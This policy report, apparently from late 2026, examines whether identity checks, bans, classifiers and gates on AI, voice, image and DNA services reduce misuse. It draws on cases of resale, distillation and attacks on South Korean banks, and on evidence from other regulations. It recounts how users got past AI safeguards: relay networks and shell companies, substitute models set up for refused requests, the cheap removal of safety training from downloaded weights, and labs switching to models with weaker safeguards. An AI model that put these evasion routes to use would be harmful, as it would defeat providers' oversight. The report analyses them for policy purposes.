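When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can demand identification, and it bans accounts that fail to comply. This makes a large pool of false accounts more expensive, since a supplier may need to find a document and a person willing to show their face for each account that attracts suspicion. The check does little to stop someone using a stolen key if the victim can pass it and does not realise why the provider is asking. Detection is also incomplete. Qian mentions that she could still use Claude from mainland China without prompting an identity check, though one person's experience is weak evidence of how often this happens.

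A second approach is to act against a whole network. Anthropic looks for the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can close them together. Alibaba's move to a second pool shows why this is necessary, but also that closing thousands of accounts may not be enough. In another case, Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported regions covert access to its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using new subscriptions under new identities.

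Bans can still be worthwhile if each one interrupts a campaign and raises its costs. Anthropic has better evidence for a measure that makes what a false account obtains less useful. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results, then turned to other models. Anthropic also has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, which makes copied answers less useful for training a rival. A provider can use both measures without knowing who the customer is.

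Stolen credentials need different treatment. Anthropic requires keys that expire after seven days in its first tier of cyber access. With such a key, the attacker who used one key for three weeks would have had at most a week, unless they could get a replacement. But the same criminals could empty a company's databases in hours, so an expiry date limits the damage more than it prevents it. A hardware security key would be harder to steal remotely, but it doesn't prevent resale, because a reseller can log in with its own device and then forward other people's requests.

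Monitoring can catch misuse that login checks miss, provided that someone can examine the requests. The life-science platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If it works well, customers with confidential data will no longer have to choose between privacy and oversight, and resellers will no longer be able to use zero data retention to avoid detection.

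It is impossible to tell from Anthropic's totals whether these countermeasures are reducing fraud. The number of exchanges it attributed to Chinese laboratories rose from 16 million in the February report to about 190 million across the five totals in September. This could reflect more fraud, better detection or the different periods covered. A fall would have been just as hard to interpret, because a company counts only the fraud it detects on its own systems, and a well-hidden reseller looks like a legitimate customer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google have also published warnings about distillation. These support the claim that the practice is common, but they have the same limitation.

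Sharing information between companies could reduce that blind spot a little. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company, and that the relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If one of those companies banned the relay, it could still offer the other's models, whereas a shared warning might let both close its accounts at once. Anthropic says it passes findings to other laboratories and to the authorities where appropriate. The most useful figures the companies could publish would be how many accounts each had closed because of another's warning, and how many of the people behind them had returned a month later.

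## Downloadable models and other supply without a gate

Document checks, bans and warnings to other companies all depend on the user having an account with the provider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no account with the developer, so the developer cannot identify them, record their requests or withdraw their access. People can already clone voices, generate faces and run capable general-purpose AI this way. DNA is the exception because it is a physical product that cannot be downloaded.

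### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit how many requests a user sends, repair weak safeguards and retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer loses these powers over any copy someone else downloads. The loss is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute.

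A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse them after it is downloaded, at least at first. But anyone who has the weights can change them. *MAIAM* cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore little evidence of how altered versions will behave, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

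Many download pages have a box that visitors tick to accept a licence. This looks like a gate, but it is an attestation. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, separates open weights with "restricted use" from "unrestricted" ones. A licence can influence a company that has lawyers and sells a public product, but it has little effect on a fraudster at home, because the developer never learns what he does with the model.

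A developer can go further and approve each download, as *MAIAM* suggests for some models below the frontier. This restricts access only as long as every approved recipient keeps the file private. A badly chosen customer of a hosted model can misuse it until the provider notices, but one who has downloaded the model can also give it to anyone else.

### Voices and faces

A downloaded voice model will clone whatever recording its user supplies, and quality is no longer much of an obstacle. Resemble AI, which required live audio for a first clone in the Consumer Reports assessment, released a free downloadable model called Chatterbox in 2025. In a blind listening test that Resemble published, about 64 percent of evaluators preferred Chatterbox's speech to that of ElevenLabs. The test is more than a year old, and Resemble had a product to promote. Listeners may also prefer a voice without mistaking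 it for a particular person's. But a telephone fraudster needs only a clone good enough to convince a worried relative.

Resemble AI's two products also show that a provider can apply few of its hosted service's controls to a downloadable model. The company could require a live recording on its hosted service. Its downloadable model, Chatterbox, puts an inaudible watermark in its audio, which may help an investigator later, but the company cannot make people who run their own copies keep the watermark.

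Users adapt general image models to reproduce one person's appearance and share the results for free as small add-on files. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 paper by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined the descriptions and download counts of such files on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified almost 35,000 files that reproduce identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the target of 96 percent of the files, and the people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

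The download count doesn't measure how many people were abusers or victims, since one person may download hundreds of files and barely use them, or make thousands of pictures with a single file. The descriptions don't show whether the people depicted consented, although many signalled that the purpose was intimate imagery. The small accounts are the most worrying part of the study, because somebody had built tools for depicting particular women whom a hosted service's list of famous faces would not protect.

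In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the Oxford total, though the two counts used different methods and users may have moved other models elsewhere. The ban could not remove copies that users had already saved, but it may have made many of the models harder to find, especially for people who would not know where to look beyond Civitai's search page.

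### Biological design tools and the molecule itself

Biologists use specialised AI models to design proteins or predict how a mutation will change a virus. Most developers of these tools are academics, who publish their work so that others can check and extend it. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most capable tools in their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They put 13 in the group with the greatest potential for misuse, and eight of those were fully open. An Epoch AI survey of 375 biological models, published the same year, found safeguards of any kind in only about 3 percent.

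The ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute, and even a tool in the highest group does not provide instructions for making a weapon. Its user still needs to know which question to ask and how to test the answer. But the figures do mean that trusted access to a hosted model such as GPT-5, where the company vets its customers for biological work, covers only part of what a biologist can get from AI, because biologists can also download specialised tools without being vetted.

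A design tool's output is a string of letters, however, and somebody has to turn it into a physical molecule. Unlike a file, which anyone can copy in seconds without permission, a gene has to be ordered, and each new order gives the supplier another chance to examine the sequence and question the customer. If models and design tools become impossible to control, the supplier may be the last company able to refuse the customer.

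People can also get DNA without an effective check. A laboratory that already has a gene can grow more of it and give samples to a colleague, and DNA can also come from suppliers that do not screen or from benchtop synthesisers already in use. But samples have to travel between people, and growing them takes equipment and skill, so a DNA supplier's mistake cannot spread around the world overnight as a leaked model can.

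DNA screening software relies largely on known sequences, so it may do worse on a design that differs from anything in nature. Better design tools could therefore weaken the checks on DNA orders even if suppliers change nothing. This is a reason to keep updating the software, and it makes suppliers' questions to customers more valuable because they don't depend on matching a known sequence.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

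For general-purpose models, a gate restricts access to a capability only until a downloadable model has it too. Several groups have tried to measure this delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability and counts the days between each major open-weight release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

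Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates since early 2025, some for general ability and others for a single skill. In July 2026, AISI measured cyber skills using narrow tasks on particular techniques and longer exercises in which a model attacked a simulated company network on its own. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

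| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
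| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some of the shorter estimates overstate the ability of open-weight models. Developers can train these models towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the result will then overstate how well the models do on unfamiliar work. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

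How far a model lags in general ability is also a poor guide to a particular danger. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release. But NIST reports that in US government tests of exploit writing, K3 failed in all 41 attempts to achieve the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. For a short time, then, someone relying on open-weight models could have nearly the best programming assistant in the world and still lack the exploit-writing skill that Project Glasswing was meant to contain.

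Zhipu's GLM-5.3 now leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could, and that its safeguards failed in most of their simulated attacks. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Zhipu and sells access to the gated alternative. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, estimates a similar lag for open-weight models.

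### How long a gate stays useful

The Mythos case shows roughly how much time a lag of this length gives defenders. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a comparable model could be downloaded about five months later. The launch partners had those five months to find and repair flaws before attackers could get similar help without an account. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had about three months. A security firm that applied when Anthropic opened its three tiers in October got no head start over GLM-5.3, although it could still use newer and presumably stronger models.

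Approval and repair both have to fit within the lag before the capability becomes freely available. Suppose the lag is six months, and a hospital waits one month for access and then takes three to find its worst flaws and install the patches. It would finish two months early. If the lag were three months, it would still be patching for a month after attackers caught up. Doubling the speed of repairs would save about six weeks, compared with two weeks for doubling the speed of reviews.

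A gate still has some value after the first open-weight rival appears, because developers keep releasing better models. At any moment it withholds the most recent few months of progress, and the protection it gives depends on how much models improved in those months. In April 2026 AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, so a gate that covered only that spring withheld a large advance. When progress is slower, a gate covering the same length of time might make almost no difference to an attacker.

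A slow defender may be in more danger after the lag than before the model existed, because an open-weight model can help attackers learn from published patches. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Some downloadable models are too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent servers or send their requests to a company that hosts it, and either provider has an account it can check. Only people who own the necessary hardware can avoid this entirely. Everyone else may have to wait about a year for a comparable model they can run at home, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics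 card matched frontier performance within a year.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for those who rent. AISI estimated that one long network exercise cost $46 with Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with comparable closed Claude models. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed less well, cost just over $1. A business that hosts open-weight models could ask its customers for identification, but customers who object can go to one of many other hosts for the same model. The proposed American rule on foreign cloud customers would have set a common minimum for identity checks, at least in the United States.

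### Removing material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model can try to make the model less dangerous instead of checking its users. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot had also trained a version without these cuts, which allows a direct comparison on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

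| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That is a real effect, and a less careful developer would not have accepted it. But without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 points from one model to the next, and they removed fewer than ten of those points. Hacking relies on programming ability, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. It reported that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test. A developer would probably struggle to remove most of the hacking skill from such a model and still have a product that programmers want.

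Competition also weakens the measure, because attackers could instead choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher according to Moonshot. A determined group could also try to restore what Moonshot left out by training the downloaded model further, though many attackers lack the expertise and money to do so.

The method may suit biology better. Ordinary customers need knowledge of dangerous pathogens less than they need programming, so a developer could perhaps leave out more of that knowledge without making the model much less useful to them. The developer would still lose some medical and scientific users, who would need to get that help from a hosted model with a legitimacy check.

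Some developers of open-weight models withhold the weights of some of their models. Epoch AI's database lists several of Alibaba's Qwen models as available only through an API, and others as having downloadable weights. A company that keeps its strongest model on its own servers can require checks before granting access. Moonshot had this option briefly, because it offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API for twelve days before releasing the weights. If serious misuse had appeared in those days, the company could still have delayed the release.

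### The South Korean bank intrusions

Attackers can use both open and commercial tools. Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed seven firms' data on roughly 68,000 people.

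The best evidence comes from the hacker's own files. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identifies infrastructure linked to the campaign, including folders that the hacker left open to the internet. The folders contained records of his AI sessions and the settings for ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses a language model to test systems for weaknesses. The hacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

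The name of an AI tool does not show which model it runs on. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that the hacker used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. It is unclear which model he used in his other Claude Code sessions. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that he used Claude itself, and Avis adds that he asked it to help him find places to sell the stolen data. If so, those requests passed through Anthropic's classifiers and left a record with the company. His requests to GLM-5.3 did neither, even though he typed them into an Anthropic product.

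A stricter identity check at Anthropic would therefore have denied this hacker one of at least four models. Two of the others were open-weight, but he does not seem to have run the main one, DeepSeek, himself. CrowdStrike thinks he probably reached it through a reseller, so someone may have had a log of his requests but little reason to read it. He may have used the open-weight model more because it was cheap and complied with his requests than because it was private.

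Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would not have found the attacker any faster, since he was "hiding behind nothing at all". CrowdStrike's analysts found personal details in the folders, and they suspect, with moderate confidence, a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. Avis is right about this case, but it is a poor basis for a general rule. Investigators learn most about attackers who make mistakes like his, and a more careful attacker would not have left his chat records on an open server.

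Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that the head of CrowdStrike's counter adversary operations put more weight on the victims' weak security than on the AI tools the hacker used. CrowdStrike sells security, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. The explanation also fits the evidence that none of the models the hacker is known to have used was the newest restricted one.

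The North Korean group Kimsuky has gone further in avoiding providers. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that the group had experimented with models on its own machines, as well as with the commercial programming tool Cursor. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*, the group set up a local model that sends no data to outside services, and used it to analyse stolen documents and automate parts of its attacks. No provider could have noticed or cut off its use of the local model. Privacy probably matters more than quality to a spy agency's hackers, since sorting stolen documents does not require a frontier model.

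### The case for open release

The same privacy benefits honest users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Without a gate, legitimate users also avoid most of the problems that identity checks cause, such as having their documents stored or being excluded because they lack the right papers.

Open weights also make their users less dependent on a few companies. AISI notes that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that someone has already downloaded, and that some safety research, including its own, needs access to the weights. *MAIAM*, which opposes open release at the frontier, accepts that it helps with independent auditing and with languages that large companies neglect. In October the German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a model for public bodies and businesses that do not want their data in American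 or Chinese clouds. If Anthropic's models had been the only ones available in June, foreign users would have had no alternative when the American government ordered their exclusion.

Supporters of open release say that it helps cybersecurity defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach this year. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A company too small to be considered for a trusted access programme can use such a system immediately. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls the argument overstated, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. His objection is strongest for organisations with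 old equipment and few technical staff. Hugging Face has neither problem, so its success is weak evidence that open models would protect those organisations.

Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He expected existing trends to accelerate, with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of harm. A wave of critical software flaws that commentators called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his argument, but he says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

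His best point is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website and then profit from what they stole. Those steps take time and expose the criminal to discovery. But AI agents can help with many of them too, and two months is too short to judge, since a careful intrusion may go unnoticed for longer than that. The flaws that came to light in October are also ambiguous, because each is evidence both of danger and of somebody finding a hole that had been there all along.

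Government review has so far concentrated on hosted models. The Next Web reports that the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but not yet open-weight ones. A review before release would arguably be more useful for an open-weight model, because the developer of a hosted model can still correct a mistake afterwards.

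## Whether gates prevent, delay or move misuse

When a provider refuses someone who means harm, the refusal may prevent the harm, delay it or move it to another company's tool. Providers can count their refusals, but they seldom learn what the refused users did next. Researchers have measured the effects of other restrictions, such as age checks on adult websites and controls on drug ingredients, and their results range from almost no lasting effect to a large one.

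### What a refused user can do

Suppose a voice-cloning service turns away a man who wants to pose as a stranger's grandson. He might give up, wait for a better free model, or settle for a less convincing clone made with a model he can already download. He might also try a company with looser checks, or return to the first one under another name.

Refusing a fraudster access to a tool prevents the harm entirely only if he gives up. Delaying him helps if others use the time to protect themselves, as software owners do when they repair flaws before attackers find them. Pushing him to a weaker tool helps if the fraud then fails more often. But if he soon finds an equally good service, the refusal delays him by an hour or two but protects nobody.

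A simple formula combines these outcomes:

reduction = g × s × (1 − d × h)

The reduction is the share of all harm from misuse that the gate prevents. Here g is the share of misuse that goes through gated services, and s is the share of that misuse the gate stops. Of the people it stops, d is the share who go elsewhere, and h is the harm they do with the substitute relative to the harm they would have done with the original. Someone who returns to the same service under a new identity counts as having gone elsewhere, with an h of 1.

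With invented values of 0.6 for g, 0.7 for s and 0.8 for d, the gate stops 42 percent of all misuse (0.6 × 0.7), but its benefit depends on the substitute.

| Harm done with the substitute (h) | Calculation | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 0.42 × (1 − 0.8) | About 8% |
| Half as much (0.5) | 0.42 × (1 − 0.4) | About 25% |
| A tenth as much (0.1) | 0.42 × (1 − 0.08) | About 39% |

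The provider would record the same number of refusals in every row. The value of h can also exceed 1, for example if a user moves from a service that blocks the worst images to one that blocks nothing. With these inputs, the gate would increase total harm if h were above 1.25.

The shares of misuse that a gate prevents, delays or moves have to be weighted by harm, because counting users can mislead. For example, a gate might turn away 90 casual users, who would each have done one unit of harm, and 10 organised criminals, who would each have done 50. If the casual users give up and the criminals go elsewhere, the gate has moved only 10 percent of the users but 85 percent of the harm (500 of 590 units).

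The formula also doesn't account for time, so an attacker who waits six months counts as stopped in a three-month study and as displaced in a year-long one. It also leaves out arrests that a provider's records make possible.

### Three cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes three cases in which the company saw part of what happened after a refusal. Each involved users in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

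| | Research platform | Influenza researcher | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and location controls | The operator was back within days of a ban | The researcher used Claude for weeks | The company reached Claude anyway |
| Safety classifiers | Blocked the high-risk requests | Kept the work off stronger models | Spoiled the results from Fable |
| Substitute | Rival models with looser safeguards | Anthropic's weakest models | Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model |
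| Likely h | Unknown, perhaps near 1 | Low, by Anthropic's estimate | Unknown, perhaps near 1 |

The platform gave life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic began investigating after its classifiers blocked a request connected with high-risk biological research. The developers had already set up a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, and after the ban they did the same for biology requests more generally. Closing the accounts therefore achieved little. The classifiers achieved more, but they may only have changed which company supplied the answer, and Anthropic cannot measure how good the competitor's answers were. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-up.

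The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. In the formula's terms, d was 1 but h was low. This is the most encouraging of the three cases, although Anthropic could observe only the researcher's use of Claude. If the researcher was also asking a competitor's model harder questions, the true h was higher.

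Zhipu wanted to train its own model on the cyber skills of an American one. When Fable's safeguards degraded the results, Zhipu's employees switched to the two other models specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3. Outsiders cannot tell how much of its cyber skill came from extraction, but switching away from Fable evidently did not stop the company from building a strong model.

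In all three cases the classifiers stopped the misuse, while the controls on identity and location failed. Because a classifier checks the request rather than the person, it still works when a banned user returns under a new name. An identity check loses most of its value once the account is in someone else's name.

Anthropic reports that in one group of accounts, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the purpose was unclear. The company's classifiers also allowed some research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow good uses while blocking bad ones when requests do not reveal intent, and that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes.

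In those programmes, identity and legitimacy checks decide whom to exempt from the classifier. Compared with a classifier that blocks everyone, they cannot reduce misuse, and they will increase it a little whenever a reviewer trusts the wrong person. They may still be very valuable, because they let a provider help a vaccine laboratory without lifting the block for everybody else.

Bans made after an investigation can also come too late, because they cut off further help but do not disable tools the user has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

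The three displacement cases show that some refused users go elsewhere, but they can't be used to estimate d, because a report on notable misuse was unlikely to include users who gave up after being refused.

### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of a partial gate online come from the United States, where 25 states have passed laws since 2023 requiring adult websites to verify that users are at least 18, not just have them tick a box. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked access in nearly all of these states, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Some other sites began checking ages.

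*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to compare states that had passed an age-verification law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one that had followed the same trend beforehand. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose a method to suit the result. Three months after the laws passed, searches were 51 percent lower for the main complying site, 48.1 percent higher for the main non-complying site, and 23.6 percent higher for VPN services, which hide a user's location. These percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from another would not give the net effect. Reason quotes the researchers' warnings that searches may not match visits and that the data do not separate adults from minors.

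Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got closer to the net effect with browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people. The records show time spent on each site even when the user has a VPN. The researchers compared people in states where Pornhub had shut down with people in states where it had not, before and after each shutdown. Their results for the top 25 sites fit the formula neatly:

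- Sites that restricted access had accounted for 51 percent of the time, so g was 0.51.
- Users kept up 59 percent of that time, mostly through VPNs, so s was 0.41.
- Half of the time that users gave up on those sites moved to sites that ignored the law, so d was 0.5.
- The researchers counted an hour on any site equally, so h was 1.

The result is a reduction of about 10 percent (0.51 × 0.41 × 0.5). Pornhub's traffic fell 54 percent, so someone who looked only at that figure would have thought the laws far more effective than they were. An AI company that publishes only its own refusals and bans gives the public a similarly incomplete view.

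Sites that never complied limited the reduction most. If all of them had complied and VPN use had been no higher, the reduction could have reached 41 percent. VPN use would probably have risen, but the calculation suggests that covering more providers can help more than tightening the check at those already covered.

These figures are an imperfect guide to AI and DNA synthesis. Brown and colleagues studied only adults, could not record private browsing windows, and followed each state for about two months after its shutdown. Pornhub also blocked everyone in those states, so the study mostly measures the effect of a closure. An identity check that admitted adults might have driven fewer of them to a VPN. The biggest difference is in h, because one free video site is much like another, whereas the newest restricted cyber model may have no close substitute for several months. But an extortionist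 has a stronger motive to find a substitute than most people looking for pornography.

### Closing illegal services

Two studies of illegal online services cover conduct closer to the misuse that gates are meant to prevent. In both cases, the authorities or a supplier shut down a service entirely.

MrDeepfakes, a well-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 when a service provider cut it off, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what followed by tracking three other sites for 48 weeks. They used posts in other pornographic categories to estimate expected deepfake activity. Activity did not fall below that estimate on any of the three sites. New posts and requests rose, and the number of new contributors also rose on some sites.

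The study cannot provide a value for d because it does not compare the increase on the three sites with the activity lost on MrDeepfakes. On one of the sites, the rise also began before the closure, and improving image tools could have increased deepfakes faster than other categories. But the sizes of the sites help explain the result. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts from 1,880 contributors, while the relevant parts of two of the other sites had more than 460,000 between them, so closing MrDeepfakes could have affected only a small share of the total.

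An international police operation against "booters" had a clearer but brief effect. Booters are websites that, for a few dollars a month, flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022, taking down about half of the booters then working. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Even so, attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect.

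The sites returned at new addresses that looked much like the old ones, but their traffic was 80 to 90 percent lower than before. A banned reseller's return within days therefore doesn't show that the ban failed, since the reseller may have lost most of its buyers. Anthropic's research platform seems to have fared better, because its users kept reaching Claude through other partners.

In one earlier case, warnings worked at least as well as enforcement. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that used search advertisements to warn potential customers that booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Many customers were teenagers who did not know they were breaking the law. A consent notice on a voice or face service may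 deter the same kind of user, even if nobody checks that the user has consent.

### Burglary, drug ingredients and banking

Criminologists have long argued about whether locks, cameras and better lighting prevent crime or move it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures and found displacement in 26 percent of 574 comparisons. Where it occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime from the measure. In 27 percent, they found a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell in places the measure did not cover. A gate could have the same effect if a fraudster who hears that one voice service now demands identification assumes that the others do too. The formula has no term for this, so it could understate the value of a gate.

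A later review is less reassuring about displacement. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* found some sign of it in 38 of 69 studies, or 55 percent. This figure differs less from Guerette and Bowers's than it appears to, because CREST counted a whole study if it showed any sign of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted comparisons. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of 43 studies, concluded that displacement was uncommon even for measures covering larger areas.

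Almost all of this evidence concerns movement from one place to another. The value of d is probably higher online, because a refused user can open another website in seconds, whereas a burglar has to travel to a new street, learn its residents' habits and risk being recognised. The reviewers know much less about changes of method or offender, which matter more for identity checks. In an example from CREST, port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened security, and supplied information or access cards. People with genuine documents who sell account verification to strangers play a similar role.

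Controls on drug ingredients are a closer match for controls on DNA synthesis, because in both a supplier withholds a physical material. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effective ones removed an ingredient that producers could not easily replace.

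American authorities disrupted the supply of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) report in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions halved. The price recovered within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly recovered within 18 months. A 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine appears to have had a much longer effect, with self-reported use still lower after seven years or more. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can change their methods or move more easily than cocaine producers. They also call for other researchers to confirm the more remarkable results.

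Checks on small purchases did much less. Many states restricted pharmacy sales of cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) found that the rules reduced the number of illegal laboratories by 36 percent, with no detectable change in the drug's price or consumption. Large producers did not buy their ingredients in pharmacies, and Mexican imports replaced much of what the small laboratories had made. One study in the review estimated that these imports offset 62 to 83 percent of the rules' effect on price, which roughly corresponds to d × h in the formula.

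The same pattern could occur in DNA synthesis if a regulator screened every university order while suppliers in other countries shipped to anyone. Shared records may not solve the problem. Queensland linked its pharmacies' sales records so that they could spot repeat buyers, and Giommoni and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent. Twenty of the 26 studies are American and 23 concern methamphetamine, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. More fundamentally, drug researchers can track prices and hospital admissions, but deliberate biological attacks are so rare that no similar study could detect a reduction in them.

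Researchers have also tested whether banks' KYC checks reduce crime. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards for anti-money-laundering rules, including customer checks, and evaluates countries on a preset schedule. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses that schedule to compare countries under evaluation, which tend to tighten their rules, with countries not yet evaluated. Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31 percent, but the researchers found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years.

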